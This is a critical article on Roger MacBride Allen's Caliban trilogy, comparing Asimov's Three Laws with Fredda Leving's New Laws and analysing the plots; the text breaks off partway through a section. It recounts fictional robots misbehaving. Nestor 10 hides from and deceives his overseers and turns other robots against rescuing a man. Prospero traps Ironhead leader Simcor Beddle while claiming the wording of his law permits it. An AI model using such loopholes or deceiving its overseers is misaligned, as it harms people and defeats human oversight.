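# Roger MacBride Allen's New Laws of Robotics in the Caliban Trilogy

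## The Three Laws, the planet Inferno and the making of the trilogy

*Isaac Asimov's Caliban* (1993), *Isaac Asimov's Inferno* (1994) and *Isaac Asimov's Utopia* (1996) are science-fiction novels by the American writer Roger MacBride Allen. They are authorised sequels to Asimov's robot stories. The trilogy is set on a planet with a failing climate, where a scientist named Fredda Leving comes to think that the rules built into every robot harm the people they protect. She writes four new rules to replace them and also builds a robot with no rules.

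The rules she rejects are the Three Laws of Robotics, which Asimov used in most of his robot fiction from the 1940s on. In a 1986 interview he guessed that, of the roughly twenty million words he had published, only the sixty that make up the Three Laws would survive a century.

### The two sets of laws

Asimov first stated all three laws together in "Runaround", a story in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding*, according to the online Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Laws of Robotics*. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", to let one come to harm. This second part, the inaction clause, is central to much of Allen's trilogy. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence.

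Each law gives way to the ones above it, so their order matters as much as their content. A robot must refuse an order to hit somebody, since the First Law outranks the Second. It must walk into a furnace if a human tells it to and no human would be harmed, since the Second outranks the Third. Asimov built his plots on conflicts between the laws and disputes over their terms, such as what counts as "human". In "Runaround", for instance, a robot with an unusually strong Third Law gets stuck between an order and its own safety.

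The table sets Leving's New Laws beside Asimov's laws, which they replace. The wording follows *Isaac Asimov's Caliban*, a fan-written TV Tropes page that quotes the novels.

| Law | Three Laws (Asimov) | New Laws (Leving) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Do not injure a human, or let one come to harm "through inaction" | Do not injure a human | The inaction clause goes |
| Second | Obey human orders, unless this conflicts with the First Law | "Must cooperate" with humans, unless this conflicts with the First Law | Cooperation replaces obedience |
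| Third | Protect yourself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law | Protect yourself, unless this conflicts with the First Law | Self-protection no longer gives way to the Second Law |
| Fourth | None | "May do anything it likes", unless this violates the First, Second or Third Law | A new permission |

The ranking changes too. Asimov's three laws are ranked in strict order. In Leving's scheme the First Law still ranks highest and the new Fourth Law ranks lowest, but the two in the middle appear to rank equally, because the New Second Law makes no exception for self-protection and the New Third Law makes none for cooperation. On the plain wording, then, no human can order a robot with these laws to destroy itself. The wording doesn't specify what the robot should do when cooperation puts it in danger.

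Only part of this was new in 1993. Asimov had already removed the inaction clause from a few robots in "Little Lost Robot" (March 1947), as SFE's entry points out. In *Robots and Empire* (1985) he instead extended the laws with a "Zeroth Law", ranked above the other three, which forbids robots to harm humanity as a whole or let it come to harm. Leving's list has no counterpart to that law. The trilogy's own additions are cooperation, self-protection that orders cannot override, and permission to do as one likes.

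The novels refer throughout to three kinds of robot. Three-Law robots have Asimov's original laws, New Law robots have Leving's four, and No Law robots have none. Nearly every robot on Inferno is a Three-Law robot.

### The planet and its people

The planet is called Inferno, which gives the second novel its title. Its people are Spacers, colonists who left Earth early and came to depend on robots for almost everything, even dressing and brushing their teeth. Spacers can live for several centuries, and their society takes nobody under fifty very seriously, so Leving, who runs her own laboratory at 35, is considered a prodigy and viewed with slight suspicion. The population is shrinking, and large parts of the capital, Hades, are empty.

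The people who terraformed Inferno, giving it an atmosphere, climate and living things fit for humans, declared the work finished before the new environment was stable. That environment is now collapsing, with no natural ecology to fall back on, and the planet is expected to freeze. Most of the inhabitants ignore the problem, and some call it a hoax.

Repairing the planet is a political problem as well as a physical one. Only the Settlers have the skill to do it. They are a later wave of colonists who reject robots, live much shorter lives than the Spacers and have a long history of hostility with them. Inferno's government has reluctantly called in a Settler team under Tonya Welton, but many Infernals suspect that the Settlers mean to keep the planet once they have repaired it. Some Settlers also destroy robots for sport.

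The loudest opposition comes from the Ironheads, a uniformed party that wants to solve the crisis with more robots and ideally have robots do everything. TV Tropes compares them with the Nazi party of the 1920s, except that the Ironheads are useless in street fights because robots have protected them from injury since birth. By the third novel they are planning the mass murder of New Law robots.

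The main figures are these:

- Fredda Leving, a roboticist in Hades, designs the New Laws and builds Caliban.
- Alvar Kresh, the sheriff of Hades, investigates the crimes in the first two novels and governs the planet in the third.
- Donald 111, Kresh's police robot and personal servant, is a Three-Law robot with sensors that help him judge whether a suspect is lying; he refuses to call robots with other laws anything but "pseudo-robots".
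- Caliban, a No Law robot, wakes up in Leving's laboratory at the start of the first novel with no idea what a law is.
- Prospero, a New Law robot and the leader of his kind, resents and despises humans.
- Chanto Grieg governs Inferno until somebody murders him in the second novel.
- Simcor Beddle leads the Ironheads and presents himself as the defender of the Infernal way of life, though what he wants is power.

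Leving names the robots she builds herself after characters in Shakespeare. Caliban, Prospero and a third robot, Ariel, all come from *The Tempest*.

### The three novels

Each book is a detective story, as Asimov's own robot novels mostly were. *Caliban* opens with Leving unconscious on her laboratory floor after a blow to the head. Caliban, newly switched on, stands over her with one arm half raised, then walks out into the city. Settler thugs try to talk him into destroying himself, which works on other robots, but he fights back and injures several of the thugs. Kresh hunts him, assuming he attacked Leving, while Leving's colleagues and Welton plant false clues to hide their own secrets. Midway through, Leving reveals the New Laws in a public lecture. The attacker turns out to be Ariel, a second No Law robot whom everybody had taken for a Three-Law robot.

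*Inferno* takes place about a year later, on the island of Purgatory, where the Settlers run the terraforming project. Two groups are bidding to build the computer that will manage the planet's ecology, one with a robotic design and one with a Settler machine, and there is corruption on both sides. Governor Grieg gives a party at his residence there, and by the end of the night he is dead in a locked room among destroyed security robots. The killer has left a device on the communications system that answers calls in Grieg's likeness. Kresh exposes the fake by asking what the governor gave him for his last birthday, because the real Grieg had abolished such gifts. Suspicion falls on Caliban and Prospero, who had visited Grieg late that evening and tried to blackmail him into freeing the New Law robots. They admit the blackmail but did not commit the murder, and their unplanned visit helps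 wreck the real plotter's scheme. Kresh solves the case and becomes governor.

When *Utopia* begins, Kresh has been governor for five years and is married to Leving. Davlo Lentrall, a scientist, proposes steering a comet into the planet to dig a channel and create a northern sea that could steady the climate. The comet would land roughly on top of Valhalla, the hidden underground city where the New Law robots live. Welton, who has seen similar schemes fail, has her people destroy Lentrall's data. Lentrall's robot destroys himself rather than help recover it, because the comet may harm humans, but a stolen copy saves the plan. Kresh submits the plan to the system that controls the planet's ecology. Half of that system is a robot mind, Unit Dee, whose handlers have told her that the planet is a simulation so that the First Law will not paralyse her. She judges that the plan has a good chance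 of working. During the evacuation, Beddle sets out to blow up Valhalla with its inhabitants still inside, and disappears. The First Law forces Donald to try to stop the comet, so he tells Dee that the planet is real, and she shuts down. Caliban finds that Prospero is holding Beddle in a trap meant to kill him, and destroys Prospero to save Beddle. Dee wakes in time to guide the comet in.

### Positronic and gravitonic brains

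Leving could have worked out the New Laws on paper at any time, but she could not have put them into a positronic brain, for a reason that Allen takes from Asimov. In Asimov's later stories, the Three Laws are part of the mathematics on which a robot's positronic brain is based, and the versions that people quote are only translations. Without the laws, there is no working theory for designing the brain. Dr. Gerrigel, a roboticist in *The Caves of Steel*, estimates that redeveloping the basic theory without them would take a century. This was less of an obstacle early in the history of robotics, when "Little Lost Robot" is set. By Leving's time, many centuries of improvements depend on the original design, and anyone who wants different laws has to discard them all and start again.

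Gubber Anshaw, a shy Spacer scientist whose affair with Welton causes some scandal, removes the obstacle by inventing the gravitonic brain, whose laws are software. The programmer can write in the Three Laws, a different set, or none. On hearing this, Kresh asks whether they just hand the robot a sheet of paper with the laws on it and hope that it reads them before it attacks anyone. The new brain also has a minor drawback, which is that it takes a long and unpredictable time to start up, while a positronic brain starts almost at once.

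Kresh's sarcasm has a serious point. The safety of Three-Law robots had rested partly on the laws themselves and partly on how hard they were to change, and Anshaw's invention removes the second safeguard. Dunn (1999) reviewed the first novel for a newsgroup in *Caliban, by Roger MacBride-Allen*. In a review of *Inferno* that he posted there the same day, he remarked that if the laws are only something embedded in a blank brain, someone could leave them out and raise an underground army of robots like Caliban. He was surprised that nobody in the novels had thought of it.

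In *Isaac Asimov's Caliban by Roger MacBride Allen*, smcleish (2002), writing as a programmer, called the premise that new laws need a new kind of brain the book's major flaw. The reviewer objected that real computers keep hardware and software apart, and that even if the old brain held the laws partly in its hardware, engineers would surely find it easier to adapt a machine they understood than to start on one they did not. The reviewer added that the hard part of getting a machine to follow the laws would be giving it usable definitions of "human" and "harm", which sounds like a job for software.

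This seems right as engineering but is less convincing as a complaint against Allen. The idea that the laws cannot be separated from the brain comes from Asimov, and a sequel that dropped it would have had to explain why nobody had changed the laws long before. The remark about definitions is more interesting, and it applies equally to the gravitonic brain, because a programmer who can write any law she likes still has to say what "cooperate" means.

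The new brain also complicates any comparison between the two sorts of robot. New Law robots and Caliban can lie, whereas Three-Law robots cannot unless the First or Second Law pushes them to it strongly enough. According to TV Tropes, the novels do not settle whether this difference comes from the laws or from the greater flexibility of gravitonic brains. The same doubt applies to other differences in behaviour, since New Law robots differ from Three-Law robots in both their brains and their laws.

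### How the books came about

Asimov had let other writers use his laws before. *Isaac Asimov's Robot City*, a series of twelve books by various writers published between 1987 and 1990, grew out of his collaboration with the publisher Byron Preiss. The two men challenged other writers to build stories on the Three Laws. Allen was a reasonable choice for a further series. He had been publishing novels since 1985, and his *The Modular Man* (1992), about people who move their minds into machines, appeared with an essay by Asimov on intelligent robots and cybernetic organisms.

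Asimov approved an outline for the three novels shortly before he died in 1992, as Neil Holford notes in his online bibliography (Holford, in *Isaac Asimov's Caliban*). Accounts differ on who thought of the New Laws. In one, which goes back to the introduction of the first novel, Allen worked them out in discussion with Asimov. In another, from a reference book, Allen had the larger share, rethinking the Three Laws and developing a new set with Asimov's permission.

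The publishers' copy gives Asimov more of the credit. A synopsis at Blackwell's, the British bookseller, says he developed "the idea of a robot subject to revised laws" in 1990 and names that robot Caliban. FictionDB's blurb for *Caliban* says he conceived Caliban before his death as the next step in robot evolution. The Locus index of science fiction refers to "an original idea by Asimov". The copy for *Isaac Asimov's Caliban* on Open Library claims less for him, saying that he "welcomed and sanctioned" the novel's challenge to the laws and that the book was written with his cooperation.

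The blurbs are the least reliable sources on detail. The publisher had reason to exaggerate Asimov's part because his name was on the cover, and the Blackwell's synopsis misdescribes the book, in which Caliban has no laws and other robots have the revised ones. The first two accounts can both be true if there was a conversation with Asimov, he gave his permission, and Allen then did a good deal of work. The introduction is the closest of these sources to the events, though it too appeared in a book that stood to gain from Asimov's involvement. Most likely, Asimov knew of the plan to change his laws, liked it, and perhaps suggested the general idea, and Allen did most of the rest.

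Asimov approved only an outline. He died before the first novel was published, and the New Laws come under real strain in the second and third. It would therefore be a mistake to quote the New Laws as his own second thoughts about the Three Laws.

Ace Books published *Caliban* as a trade paperback in March 1993, and Millennium published it in Britain that August. Ralph McQuarrie's cover shows a grey robot, although the plot depends on Caliban being red, because the police find flecks of red paint at the crime scene. Ace followed with *Inferno* in 1994 and *Utopia* in 1996.

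### Reception

Reviewers mostly liked *Caliban* as a detective story but had reservations about it as an inquiry into robots. Publishers Weekly's *Caliban* (1993) called the novel "always interesting" but complained that Allen passed up chances to explore how robots programmed not to harm people can still endanger them, over the long run, by making them dependent. Leving's two public lectures in the novel cover nearly that subject, and Dunn thought they "brought the book to a halt". In The Science Fiction Review's *Isaac Asimov's Caliban by Roger MacBride Allen*, the reviewer enjoyed the second lecture, which analyzes the Three Laws.

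Dunn and smcleish both thought Kresh a weaker detective hero than Asimov's Elijah Baley, an Earthman among Spacers. Dunn preferred *Inferno* and had trouble putting it down until the chapter with the solution, which he reread twice without following. He also thought the New Laws were so vague that Prospero could take them to mean anything.

Damien Broderick reviewed *Caliban* in the *New York Review of Science Fiction* in November 1993, and David Alexander Smith reviewed it there in October 1995, according to the listings at Author Wars' *Isaac Asimov's Caliban*. SFE's *Allen, Roger MacBride* gives the novel a single sentence, describing it as a further variation on Asimov's law-driven plots, and finds Allen's own Hunted Earth novels potentially more interesting. Ordinary readers have been slightly kinder. The novel averages 3.63 out of five on LibraryThing's *Isaac Asimov's Caliban*, where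 comments range from delight at a proper robot mystery to the complaint that the trilogy is merely competent.

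## The argument against robots that protect and obey

Leving makes her case in two public lectures in *Caliban*. In the first, she describes what robots have done to the people of Inferno. In the second, which The Science Fiction Review places in chapter 14, she discusses the Three Laws.

### "What are humans good for?"

The idea came to her one morning at home, when her robot was unavailable to dress her. Although she was one of the leading scientists on the planet, she discovered that she did not know how to put on her own clothes. TV Tropes lists that morning as one of three unlikely events that start the trilogy's plot, along with the invention of the gravitonic brain and Inferno's decision to call in the Settlers.

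In the lecture, Leving argues that most Spacers on Inferno do nothing, know how to do nothing, and could not look after themselves without a robot. She has seen people order capable robots to stand underwater holding a sailboat's anchor line, and she knows a woman who keeps one robot only to brush her teeth and hold the brush between brushings. Leving ends by asking what humans are good for, and answers "not much".

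Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Robots on Inferno do nearly everything that people could do for themselves.
2. People who never do a thing lose the skill, or never learn it.
3. People without skills stop starting things on their own initiative.
4. People without initiative will not make the effort to save their planet, even when it is plainly failing.
5. So robots endanger the people they look after.

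The examples from the lecture mostly support the first two premises. The rest of the argument is partly a reconstruction from the events of the novel, though Publishers Weekly read the book the same way, concluding that the Infernals' dependence on robots had taken away even their motivation to prevent the collapse.

The novel supports the first premise throughout. Spacers order robots to write their books and paint their pictures. An Infernal would sooner go out naked than without a robot, so Donald, the sheriff's robot, is astonished that Leving comes to work without one. Leving's trouble dressing herself is good evidence for the second premise, since dressing is easy to learn and she is clearly able to learn.

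The third premise is harder to establish, because some people who can't do small things evidently still attempt large ones. Leving depended on a valet and still ran a laboratory at 35. Davlo Lentrall, the scientist behind the comet plan in *Utopia*, has an obedient robot attending him, yet he designs and builds a simulator that the best Settler models cannot match.

The best evidence for the third premise comes from Kresh. As a young policeman he investigated the death of a famous art critic who died of idleness after becoming obsessed with doing less and less. Kresh remembers the case while trying to sleep, then dreams it from the dying man's point of view. Because Allen gives this story to a sceptical sheriff rather than to Leving, it doesn't read as a debating point. Still, the critic is one extreme case, and the word "obsessed" suggests an illness as much as a habit.

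Other causes could explain some of what Leving attributes to robots in the fourth premise. TV Tropes calls the failing planet an unsubtle climate change allegory, and the real people it is aimed at ignore a slow disaster without having robot servants. The Spacers' long lives and distrust of the young would also slow down any society.

### Protection and obedience

Leving objects to the First Law because a robot that must prevent harm will keep people away from anything risky, and people who never take risks lose the nerve to take them. She also objects to the Second Law because a robot that must obey will take on any task, however silly, so its owner never has to make an effort.

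The anchor line and the toothbrush are examples only of obedience, since holding one's own toothbrush is not dangerous. Donald is a better example of protection. In the opening chapter of *Calibán* (Allen, 1993), the Spanish edition of the first novel, he reflects that robots are the shield between humans and the dangers of the world. He dislikes the thought of Kresh ever piloting his own aircar, especially at night, when Kresh is half asleep and in a bad mood.

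Fear of robots that protect and obey is older than Allen's trilogy. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots directed to serve, obey and guard people from harm end up forbidding almost every human activity, because almost every activity carries some risk. Williamson's robots hardly obey people, but on Inferno people still get their way most of the time, so Leving also needs the complaint about obedience.

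The critic's death is a puzzle for Leving because, under the inaction clause, his robots should have saved him from idleness, and they evidently did not. Perhaps they recognised a fall or a fire as harm but not a comfortable decline, or perhaps they judged that forcing him out of his chair would hurt him more. In either case he died because the First Law protected him too little, whereas Leving complains that it protects people too much. Both claims can be true if the law makes robots respond strongly to sudden injury and hardly at all to gradual injury. Publishers Weekly wanted more from Allen on this point. *Utopia*, published three years after that review, gives the First Law a much larger role, but it mostly shows robots obstructing people rather than making them helpless.

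### Kaelor, a robot with a weakened First Law

If the First Law makes robots too protective, the obvious remedy is to weaken it. Even in a positronic brain, a designer can do this within limits by adjusting how strongly each law acts, which the novels call its potential.

The opening of *Caliban* shows what the adjustment is for. A small maintenance robot, Daabor 5132, finds Leving bleeding on the laboratory floor. It knows that she is badly hurt and that clumsy help could hurt her more. The conflict between its duty to act and its duty not to injure damages its brain and makes it stutter. When Donald asks who sent the other robots away that evening, Daabor 5132 tries to reconcile an order to keep silent with the harm that their absence has caused, and it freezes permanently. Donald feels the same conflict as he watches the medical robots work, but he gets through it because Leving set his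 potentials for police work.

Lentrall has gone further with his assistant, Kaelor. Allen (1996) explains in *Utopía*, the Spanish edition of the third novel, that Lentrall had earlier joined Operation Snowball, a project that examined many dangerous possibilities to find the safest procedure. Few Three-Law robots on the planet would work on it. Almost none would even have helped him formulate the comet problem, because they would have reasoned that a simulation would make it easier for a real comet to hit a real planet. So he ordered a custom robot with the First Law set as low as possible, after a long argument with its designer, a conservative man reluctant to restrict the law at all.

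At first the remedy works. Kaelor helps with the simulations, and when Lentrall celebrates a successful impact, Kaelor goes through the assumptions behind it. Lentrall has assumed that the comet will survive the explosion that diverts it. He has not dealt with how the comet will heat up as it nears the sun, he is unsure how to control the jets of gas, and he has chosen the number of fragments arbitrarily. Kaelor also sees no way to achieve the precision that the final approach needs. Lentrall answers that if they waited to solve every problem, they would never begin. Kaelor still wonders whether Lentrall can do it without killing anyone.

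Both of them have a point, and nothing here looks like the smothering that Leving complains of. Kaelor is gloomy but a useful colleague, and Lentrall remains as ambitious as ever. On this evidence, an Infernal could accept much of Leving's criticism but reject her solution, arguing that the planet's robots have their First Law set unusually high and that it should be set lower.

Welton's agents destroy Lentrall's data, including the comet's location. Kaelor's memory seems to hold the only remaining record. When Lentrall and Leving try to get the figures out of him, he destroys his own brain.

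The ranking of the laws accounts for this fairly well. The Second Law requires Kaelor to answer, but the First Law outranks it, and the figures could be used to bring a comet down on people. If he only refused, a skilled roboticist might still find the figures in his head, and the inaction clause forbids him to let that happen. The Third Law would normally keep him from destroying himself, but it ranks last. Lentrall's designer had weakened the First Law but kept it ranked first, so Kaelor could discuss a comet strike as a hypothetical but could not hand over the means of causing one.

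The First Law also seems to support the opposite choice, because the planet is freezing and withholding the comet lets people come to harm. Kaelor acts on the more immediate danger. Asimov's Zeroth Law, which puts humanity as a whole above any individual, might have led him to weigh the dangers differently, but Three-Law robots on Inferno do not have it.

The scene is limited evidence against the Three Laws, because Welton, a human with no built-in laws, tried to destroy the same information before Kaelor did. Caution about dropping a comet on an inhabited planet is not a flaw unique to robots. But Welton can listen to a counterargument or lose a vote, while Kaelor cannot compromise once he sees the harm as real. His death doesn't stop the plan, since Jadelo Gildern, Beddle's deputy in the Ironheads, has already stolen a copy of the data, which he gives to Kresh. It does change Lentrall,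 whose guilt over Kaelor eventually turns him against his own project, so the robot does sap a human's initiative, though through remorse.

### Unit Dee and the lie about the planet

With the data back, Kresh needs to know whether the plan will work, so he takes it to the terraforming control system, which pairs two machines known as the Twins. Unit Dum is a Settler computer without a mind, while Unit Dee is a robot and therefore bound by the First Law.

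Dee is an odd choice to manage the climate of an inhabited planet. The job requires decisions that will hurt some people, and a robot that hesitates over a head wound presumably could not make them. Her handlers have solved this by telling her that the planet is a simulation, and they take great care that she does not learn otherwise.

The lie works because a robot can apply the laws only according to what it believes. Asimov had already made this point in *The Naked Sun* (1957), where his detective Elijah Baley says that the First Law forbids a robot only from doing what, "to its knowledge", will harm a human. In *Caliban*, during a discussion of whether anyone could build a killer robot, Welton mentions the overseer robots of the planet Solaria from *Robots and Empire*. Those robots recognise only people who speak with a Solarian accent as human, so they can kill anyone else without breaking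 the First Law.

Lentrall weakened the First Law, but Dee's handlers have in effect switched it off by convincing her that the people of Inferno are imaginary. The law cannot restrain her on behalf of people she doesn't think exist. This is more drastic than Leving's four laws, which still forbid robots to injure humans. While Dee believes the lie, the people of Inferno depend on her handlers' care and the accuracy of her calculations. In return they get a judgement on the comet plan, which ordinary Three-Law robots would have refused to help with.

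Donald ends the arrangement. Shortly before the impact, he hears that Beddle is missing and will die unless someone stops the comet. The inaction clause requires him to act, so he contacts the robots in the area, who begin a search, and tells Dee that the planet is real. She shuts down while the comet is already on its way, leaving the people on the ground with few options for the final steering.

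Donald's choice is the strongest evidence in the trilogy for the complaint about protection. He injures nobody and tells no lies, but to save one man he knows is in danger, he takes away the best means of guiding a comet towards an inhabited planet, which could endanger everyone else there. Stupidity cannot explain this, since in *Caliban* he identifies the attacker before any human does. His police settings don't prevent it either, because they let him keep working around harm he can do nothing about, and here he can do something.

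Dee shuts down just after learning that every decision she has made affected real people. Her shutdown looks more like what happened to the maintenance robot in Leving's laboratory, on a far larger scale, than like a refusal.

While Dee is silent, Caliban sends the searching robots a message that the situation is under control and they can turn around. When she wakes, she asks to speak to Kresh and confirms that her handlers had lied to her. She then asks whether he believes Caliban's message about saving Beddle. Kresh says he does, and Dee decides that she can manage the comet without a First Law conflict.

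The lie may still have been necessary, even though Dee, a Three-Law robot, ends up guiding a comet into a populated planet after she learns the truth. By then the comet was coming whatever she did, and an unguided impact would have threatened more people than a guided one, so the First Law gave her a reason to help. Nothing in the episode suggests that she would have endorsed the plan at the outset, when the safest course was to leave the comet alone. The episode does suggest that Three-Law robots can cope with more truth than their makers assume, at least when someone can reassure them about the person in danger. Dee also wants Kresh's judgement rather than his orders. The Second Law could not have settled the matter, because no order from him could outrank her worry about Beddle.

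### The case for keeping the old robots

The loudest defenders of the old arrangement are the Ironheads, but they are poor advocates, since Beddle is after power and Gildern doesn't even pretend to believe in the cause. A better case for it is that people who are safe from injury and free from drudgery have something real to lose. Leving's question about what humans are good for assumes that they have to be good for something, and an Ironhead could reply that a person doesn't need to be useful to have a good life. This reply fails on Inferno because the planet is freezing and the comfort can't last. On a healthy Spacer world, Leving would need a further argument.

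The trilogy's history also gives the Ironheads' case some support. *Caliban* opens with an extract from a fictional history of colonisation by Sarhir Vadid, in which the Spacers, with the aid of their robots, terraformed fifty worlds and created a culture of great beauty and refinement. Only afterwards did they settle down to enjoy the robots' labour, so if robots destroy ambition, they do it slowly. Leving could answer that the first colonists had urgent work to do and fewer robots to do it with. That is plausible, but it puts the blame on the number of robots and the lack of anything to strive for, rather than on the laws.

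Kresh's early doubts come from his work as a policeman. When he first hears about robots with other laws, a robot is the main suspect in the attempted murder of the woman who wants to change the laws. He also sees night attacks becoming more common in Hades. In these attacks, one human assaults another and flees, and a robot nearly always finds the victim and reports the crime. To him, Three-Law robots must look like the most law-abiding inhabitants of the city, and it is reasonable to ask why anybody would start by changing them. But he is not a simple defender of the old way, since he flies his own aircar to work off a bad temper and is the one who dreams that the critic dies.

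The Settlers agree with much of Leving's diagnosis, but their simpler solution is to do without robots. According to Vadid, some of their fear was an irrational fear of metal monsters roaming the landscape, and some was about jobs. Their most serious worry was that robots would "relieve humanity of its spirit, its will, its ambition", in the words of Allen's English text. The Settlers' history supports their view, since they spread across the galaxy while the Spacers stood still. Vadid publishes at Baleyworld, a Settler world, and may be biased, but the extract attributes the views of both sides more to faith, fear and tradition than to careful reasoning.

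The Settlers have given up machines with minds but still use other clever machines. Their police let autopilots fly their patrol cars. Spacer police have to fly by hand, because the job sometimes calls for dangerous flying and the First Law would not allow a robot pilot to do it. In this one case, the duty to protect, which Leving blames for making people timid, has preserved a human skill. The Settlers' use of autopilots is open to question too, since a pilot can forget how to fly by relying on a mindless machine just as easily as on a robot.

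Inferno could hardly get rid of its robots overnight, because its people cannot dress themselves and repairing the planet takes labour.

### Too obedient or too many

Inferno eventually tries a compromise. By the time of *Utopia*, most of its robots work on the terraforming project instead of serving as personal attendants. This leaves the Three Laws unchanged and only reduces the number of robots available to each household.

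Several of Leving's examples depend on robots being cheap and plentiful. People use a robot as an anchor because wasting one doesn't matter. A woman with only one robot would soon find it something better to do than hold her toothbrush, and would brush her own teeth. But rationing robots would not have taught Leving to dress herself, since one valet is enough to keep a person from ever learning.

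Merely replacing obedience with something milder would not help either. Twenty robots that chose to dress people, cook for them and paint their pictures would leave them just as helpless as robots that had to. The argument from lost skills is against having everything done for you, so a robot's freedom to refuse matters only if it sometimes does refuse.

A separate argument in *Caliban* does count against obedience itself. In a passage that David Switzer quotes in his review of the novel, a speaker says that Spacers have "firm, unquestioned faith" in robots and yet "despise the thing we worship". This claim is about how constantly giving orders affects a person's character, so it would apply even to someone who owned one robot and could dress perfectly well without it. It needs its own evidence, and the anchor lines and toothbrushes are weak evidence for it because they show waste more clearly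 than contempt.

A scene early in *Utopia* suggests that obedience leaves people more freedom than Leving acknowledges. Justen Devray, who now commands the planet's police, spends a night watching the entrance to the Settlers' underground city. He has two robots with him that could do the job at least as well as he can, and he finds the thought depressing. He stays because he wants to learn the work. His robots would take over if he told them to, but they don't insist, and he can resist the temptation. People can't refuse a robot's protection in the same way, because the First Law makes it act whether or not they agree. Rationing robots doesn't solve this problem, since it took only one, Donald, to shut down the machine that was steering the comet.

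## The New First Law: no duty to prevent harm

The New Laws let people refuse a robot's protection by dropping the inaction clause, and with it the robot's duty to protect them.

A robot with Leving's law may watch a man drown, or keep quiet about a murder that somebody else is planning. It is also harder to enlist in an emergency. In "Runaround", one of the men frees the stuck robot by walking into heat that would kill him, which forces the robot to rescue him, but a New Law robot could have left him there.

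Removing the duty to prevent harm also removes the word "harm" from the First Law. Asimov's law, as Allen (1994) prints it in *Isaac Asimov's Inferno*, forbids robots to "injure" people and requires them to prevent "harm", which is a broader term. In Asimov's early story "Liar!", a mind-reading robot tells people comforting lies because he counts hurt feelings as harm. Leving's law keeps only "injure", so it is unclear whether it protects anyone from being frightened, humiliated or locked up.

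### Clough's commandment

Asimov worked out the laws in 1940 with the magazine editor John W. Campbell, as Roger Clarke recounts on his website. Campbell maintained that the laws were already in Asimov's head and only needed stating. Asimov traced the inaction clause to "The Latest Decalogue", a poem by the Victorian writer Arthur Hugh Clough that rewrites the Ten Commandments for people who would like to keep them without any sacrifice. Its version of the commandment against killing is "Thou shalt not kill; but need'st not strive / Officiously to keep alive."

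Asimov's inaction clause requires a robot to strive to prevent harm. Leving's law comes close to adopting Clough's commandment without the satire, though she has a better reason for it than the people he was mocking. Doctors sometimes quote the couplet seriously, as a warning against prolonging a dying patient's life by every available means. They emphasize "officiously", and Leving would too, since she objects to the officious striving of Inferno's robots.

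Asimov later compared the laws with the design of ordinary tools, and his First Law for tools was that they must be safe to use. A hammer is not expected to stop its owner from falling off a ladder. By that standard, Leving's law is the normal requirement for a machine, and the inaction clause is an extra demand on machines that can perceive danger.

### "Little Lost Robot"

"Little Lost Robot", a 1947 story reprinted in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), is about a research station that removes the same clause from the First Law. Physicists at the station, Hyper Base, sometimes have to stand briefly in gamma radiation too weak to hurt them. Ordinary robots will not allow it. If the radiation is very weak, the nearest robot drags the physicist out, and work stops until someone has cleared the robots away. Slightly stronger radiation destroys the robot's brain before it can reach him.

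The staff explain that a man can safely stay there for half an hour, but the robots answer that he might forget and stay for an hour. The staff also point out that the robots are destroying themselves on a remote chance, and strictly order them to keep out. Neither works, because self-preservation is only the Third Law and obedience only the Second. The base has had two radiation accidents, neither fatal, so the robots are preventing very little harm.

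The general in charge, Kallner, decides that he must either give up robots or change the First Law. The manufacturer secretly supplies a dozen Nestor robots whose First Law forbids them to harm humans but doesn't require them to prevent harm. This is close to the strongest possible case for removing that duty, because the people at risk are trained adults who have accepted a small danger, and the rescues cause greater losses than the radiation does.

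Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robopsychologist, is appalled. One of her objections concerns motive. Robots are stronger than people and in some ways cleverer, she says, so they must resent taking orders, and only the First Law keeps the resentment harmless. Her colleague Peter Bogert, a mathematician, replies that the First Law is still there and challenges her to name one way in which a modified robot could hurt somebody. She gives him an example, which works as follows:

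1. A robot lets go of a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it is strong and fast enough to catch the weight before it lands. Letting go injures nobody.
2. The weight falls. Gravity is now moving it, and the robot is "no longer the active medium".
3. The robot changes its mind and does not catch the weight. This is inaction, which the modified law permits.

The man is dead, and at no step has the robot broken its law. Bogert calls this "an awful stretch of imagination".

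The robot's change of mind matters because a law against harming people might well stop a robot from letting go if it intended the weight to land. Calvin's robot can let go innocently and do wrong only afterward, by doing nothing, so a stricter ban on harmful acts would not stop it. Some duty to prevent harm would be needed.

A physicist loses his temper with one of the modified robots, Nestor 10, swears at him and tells him to go and lose himself. Nestor 10 obeys by hiding among 62 identical-looking ordinary robots. To find him, Calvin drops a weight towards a seated man and has it knocked aside at the last moment. The ordinary robots cannot help leaping forward, and Nestor 10 leaps too, though he is able to hold back. She repeats the test with cables in the robots' path that they believe will electrocute them. She expects only Nestor 10 to sit still, but all 63 robots do.

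Overnight, Nestor 10 has persuaded the other robots that a robot destroyed on the way to a man saves nobody and can't save the next person either. He gives himself away in a later test because he knows more about radiation than the others do, and he tries to attack Calvin before gamma rays stop him. She thinks what remained of his First Law was still holding him back.

Calvin's example of a robot killing someone by letting a weight fall remains hypothetical in the story. Bogert finds the other modified robots unusually friendly, and the base has used them for nine months without trouble. Nestor 10's problems start with a furious order and grow into a need to prove himself cleverer than humans, which supports Calvin's point about resentment much better than her point about the weight. The cable test counts against relying on the full First Law. Sixty-two robots with the inaction clause intact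 watched a man in apparent danger of death and did nothing, because another robot had persuaded them not to act.

### Prospero's trap

In *Utopia*, a robot carries out something like Calvin's example, with a comet in place of the weight. Caliban discovers this only hours after assuring the police commander, Devray, that New Law robots can no more harm humans than Three-Law robots can.

Prospero learns of Beddle's plan to bomb Valhalla from Norlan Fiyle, who sells information for a living. Prospero hides aboard the aircar carrying Beddle and the bomb, kills the five robots on board and takes Beddle prisoner. He then seals Beddle in a steel box about the size of a coffin and wheels it along the bottom of a lake to the hidden city.

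Caliban finds Beddle and Prospero in Prospero's office about three hours before the comet hits. A row of light beams, from floor to ceiling, divides the room. Beddle is on one side and Prospero is on the other with a bomb, which will explode if anything interrupts a beam. The comet will kill Beddle if he stays, and the bomb will kill him if he leaves.

Prospero has been careful not to injure Beddle's body. The box had bottled air, a mask and a device for removing carbon dioxide. Beddle has water, food, clean clothes, a toilet and a bed. Caliban assumes that the drug used to knock Beddle out was safe. Beddle is also dazed, filthy with sweat and so frightened that at first he doesn't notice who has come in. His condition would count under a standard of "harm", but Prospero's law uses only the word "injure".

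He says he has injured nobody and has merely offered other people options. His defence differs for each way Beddle could die.

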